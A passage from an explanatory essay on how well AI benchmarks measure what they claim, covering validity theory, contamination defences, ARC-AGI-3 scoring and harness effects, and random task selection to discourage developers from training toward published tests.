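| Reuses human exams or earlier datasets | 38.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Picks at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned ideas that researchers still dispute, such as harmlessness. The review covers only conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks that companies release themselves.

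Bean and colleagues recommend that test builders define the ability they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused material, prepare for leaks, use statistics, study the models' errors and explain why the test measures that ability. They also offer these eight recommendations as an interactive checklist.

Bean and colleagues try their checklist on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It does fairly well, because its creators defined what they were testing and wrote new questions. But a model can lose marks for bad arithmetic even when its reasoning is sound. Bean and colleagues suggest asking for an expression that a program then evaluates, so the answer to the question about Janet's ducks would be (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 instead of 18. They would also add held-back questions and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps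 developers find copies of the test in their training data. They accept GSM8K as a test of school maths but are more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity, under which a test of "mathematical reasoning" would have to meet different requirements.

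Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in the scores. To meet this standard, the builder of a maths benchmark would have to find the mechanism that does mathematical reasoning inside a model and show that it produces the score. Researchers have identified mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

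In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. A test builder would list those conclusions and defend each one. Claims 1 to 5 are such a list, so a test could be valid for claim 2 but not for claim 5. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in saying what mathematical reasoning is.

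In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining an ability by its expected relationships with other abilities and with observable results. They called these relationships a nomological network. The builder of a maths reasoning test, for example, would predict that its scores should agree closely with those from another maths reasoning test, rise with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. If the real scores don't fit these predictions, either the test or the theory is wrong, and it can be hard to tell which.

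Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without assuming that a model has a reasoning faculty. It is also easier to apply to models than to people, since one model can take hundreds of tests.

Nearly all benchmark scores rise together as models get larger and newer, so a poor maths test would pass most checks for expected correlations, and a good one might fail the checks for expected independence. Comparing models of similar size and date reduces this problem. The inferential account is more practical for someone with a particular decision to make, because it starts from what they want to conclude.

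### Five defences and their costs

A carefully built test can still lose its value once developers aim at it. These are the main defences:

| Defence | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Developers can't easily train on the exact questions | Outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test |
| Regularly renewed questions | Older models can't have seen the new ones | Constant writing, and difficulty that varies between editions |
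| Generated variants | Thousands of new questions for very little money | The templates stay the same, and developers can generate variants too |
| Tasks unlike anything in training | Evidence that a model can handle something new | Expensive design, and novelty that wears off |
| Outside audits | Independent checks on the quality of a test | Expert time, and no protection against targeted training |

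A test can rarely be kept completely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Private questions can also be expensive to produce. Scale AI's private counterpart to GSM8K cost about $150 for each question that passed the checks, even though they were only school-level maths problems.

A renewed test doesn't have to come from the same people. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game that is nearly ten years old, and then its less familiar 2026 sequel. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't prove that Astra plays the new game better, but prior knowledge can't explain all of its success.

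Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a series of outside audits, in October 2026. In one batch of eight benchmarks, it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and the other four lacked enough information for a verdict. Epoch AI also builds benchmarks, so someone else would need to audit those.

Another option is to mark the reasoning as well as the answer, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper points out that a model that has seen three school maths questions may have to reason its way through a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by habit. The written steps could help tell these cases apart, provided they reflect how the model reached its answer. Some companies hide their models' full reasoning, so outsiders often can't mark it.

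### ARC-AGI and designed novelty

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to keep giving models unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and five minutes in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025.

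ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the team built 135 of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the team kept only games that at least two of them finished. To check that two games were different, the team asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, which is close to asking whether the games share a template.

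The score depends on how many moves the model makes:

level score = (moves by a typical successful person / moves by the model)²

The test caps credit for speed slightly above human performance and gives later levels more weight. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and the test stops a model that takes more than five times as many.

The table shows how quickly scores rose. For ARC-AGI-2, it gives the score of the best model in each family. The figures come mainly from *Results* and other reports by ARC Prize. Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

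| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

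The scoring rule exaggerates the speed of the rise, because halving the number of moves quadruples the score. But a model that finished the first three levels of every five-level game, however slowly, would score at least 1.6%. The models of March 2026 were therefore mostly failing the games, and Astra did learn to play them.

### Had the models practised?

By the end of 2025, the grid puzzles were no longer new to the leading models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a sign of this in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers in the ARC format.

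Keeping puzzles private doesn't prevent this kind of preparation if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. Chollet and colleagues believe the leading models benefited from something like this, but they couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. A model's knowledge of the colours only proves that it has seen ARC material, which has been public since 2019.

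For ARC-AGI-3, the team therefore made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. It also found that software hand-built for particular games didn't carry over to others. With software designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

These precautions make it unlikely that Astra succeeded by memorising games, but they can't rule out practice on large numbers of invented games in the same format. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, and reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also says that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear end points. The result is good evidence for part of claim 4 and weak evidence for claim 5.

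Someone who had seen only Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 would probably have expected larger gains on other tests. Astra scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index, 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On a test of long office projects, it gained about 90 Elo points, equivalent to beating its predecessor about 63% of the time. On tasks from 44 occupations, it lost about 45 points, equivalent to winning 44% of the time.

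Designers who rely on novelty should expect their tests to stay informative only briefly. ARC-AGI-2 separated the leading models for a little over a year, and ARC-AGI-3 did so for about six months. ARC-AGI-3 is still useful for testing weaker models. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its high score on the older puzzles was a poor predictor of how it would handle the newer test's unfamiliar games.

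### Two scores for the same model

Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same private games. The difference is in what the surrounding software lets the model remember.

OpenAI had raised this problem in July. The standard set-up at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old messages. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both the standard score and an adapted one, which uses the memory features each company designed for its model.

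The standard score compares models under the same conditions, and the adapted score is closer to what a customer gets, so both are reasonable to measure. The two can rank models differently. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79% on the standard set-up, above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but in ARC Prize's table Fable's adapted score of 97.7% is below Astra's 100%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, the software surrounding the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features when it scored 38.3%, and it was playing the easier public games, so most of the rise to Astra's 99.9% must have come from the new model. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would be equally misleading, because only Astra had the extra memory in that comparison.

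Memory over hundreds of moves matters much less for a maths question that fits on a page. Even so, one model's score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings, according to The Decoder's account of tests by Epoch AI. That six-point range is wider than the 3.4 points that separated the six leading models in OpenAI's September announcement.

### Why keeping the questions secret isn't enough

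Even when no question leaks, developers can train for the kind of task a test contains. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks society needs, but knows only some of them. The developer wants the highest published score, so if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best model for society if it omits important tasks.

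The proposed remedy is to draw the tasks at random after the developer has chosen its model. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, maths and medicine, and a model's score on each is 100 times the square root of the share of its effort that the developer puts into that task.

| What the developer expects | Maths | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is certain to be maths | 100 | 0 | 50 |
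| An 80% chance of maths | 97 | 24 | 61 |
| An equal chance of each | 71 | 71 | 71 |

Uncertainty makes the developer prepare more broadly. The maths score falls, but the average rises. In the paper's general result, the loss to society is at most:

4 × B × d

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and d measures how far the developer's expectations are from society's needs, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The limit is loose. In the middle row d is 0.3, so the formula allows a loss of up to 120 points, while the actual loss is about 10.

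A single random task gives a very noisy score, so a practical test would use more. But the developer learns from each published result what the evaluator tends to choose. In the paper's model of repeated testing, with 400 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the upper limit on the loss reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds. The evaluator has to keep adding neglected kinds of task, for example by following up users' complaints. Truong and colleagues warn that many benchmarks are instead published in full and rarely updated.

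The mechanism depends on some strong assumptions:

- The developer cares only about its expected published score.
- It knows about important tasks that the evaluator has missed, and believes they might appear on the test. If it knows that the evaluator can test only maths, random selection won't make it work on medicine.
- Its expectations roughly match what society needs.
- The evaluator acts in society's interest and can keep its choices hidden.

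In the paper's simulations, developers also have fixed capacity, so improving one skill means neglecting another. Real developers often face a milder trade-off, which weakens the pressure to specialise. The simulations use real scores from 48 models on a multiple-choice benchmark but simulate the developers' behaviour, so they can't show how companies would respond.

Secret tests are also harder for the public to check, and new tasks take work to add. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, gained only about 20 in five years. Still, a test organiser could adopt part of the idea with little effort by announcing a broad range of subjects and choosing among them only after developers have submitted their models.

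### A short form for reporting a score

Whoever publishes a score can make it much easier to interpret by adding four entries. Here is how they might look for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim made | The model can learn small, unfamiliar games with fixed rules, which is part of claim 4. On 55 private games it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. |
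| Preparation known | Developers had access to 25 public games from March 2026. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. |
| Altered-question result | ARC Prize reports none. One possible test is to change a rule in a game that the model has already solved. |
| Comparison outside the test | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it gained 6 points on a general index and did slightly worse on tasks from 44 occupations. |

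For a maths score, the third entry should give one result on problems with new names and numbers and another on problems where the usual method fails. If the second entry is mostly blank, as it often will be, the last two entries matter more.
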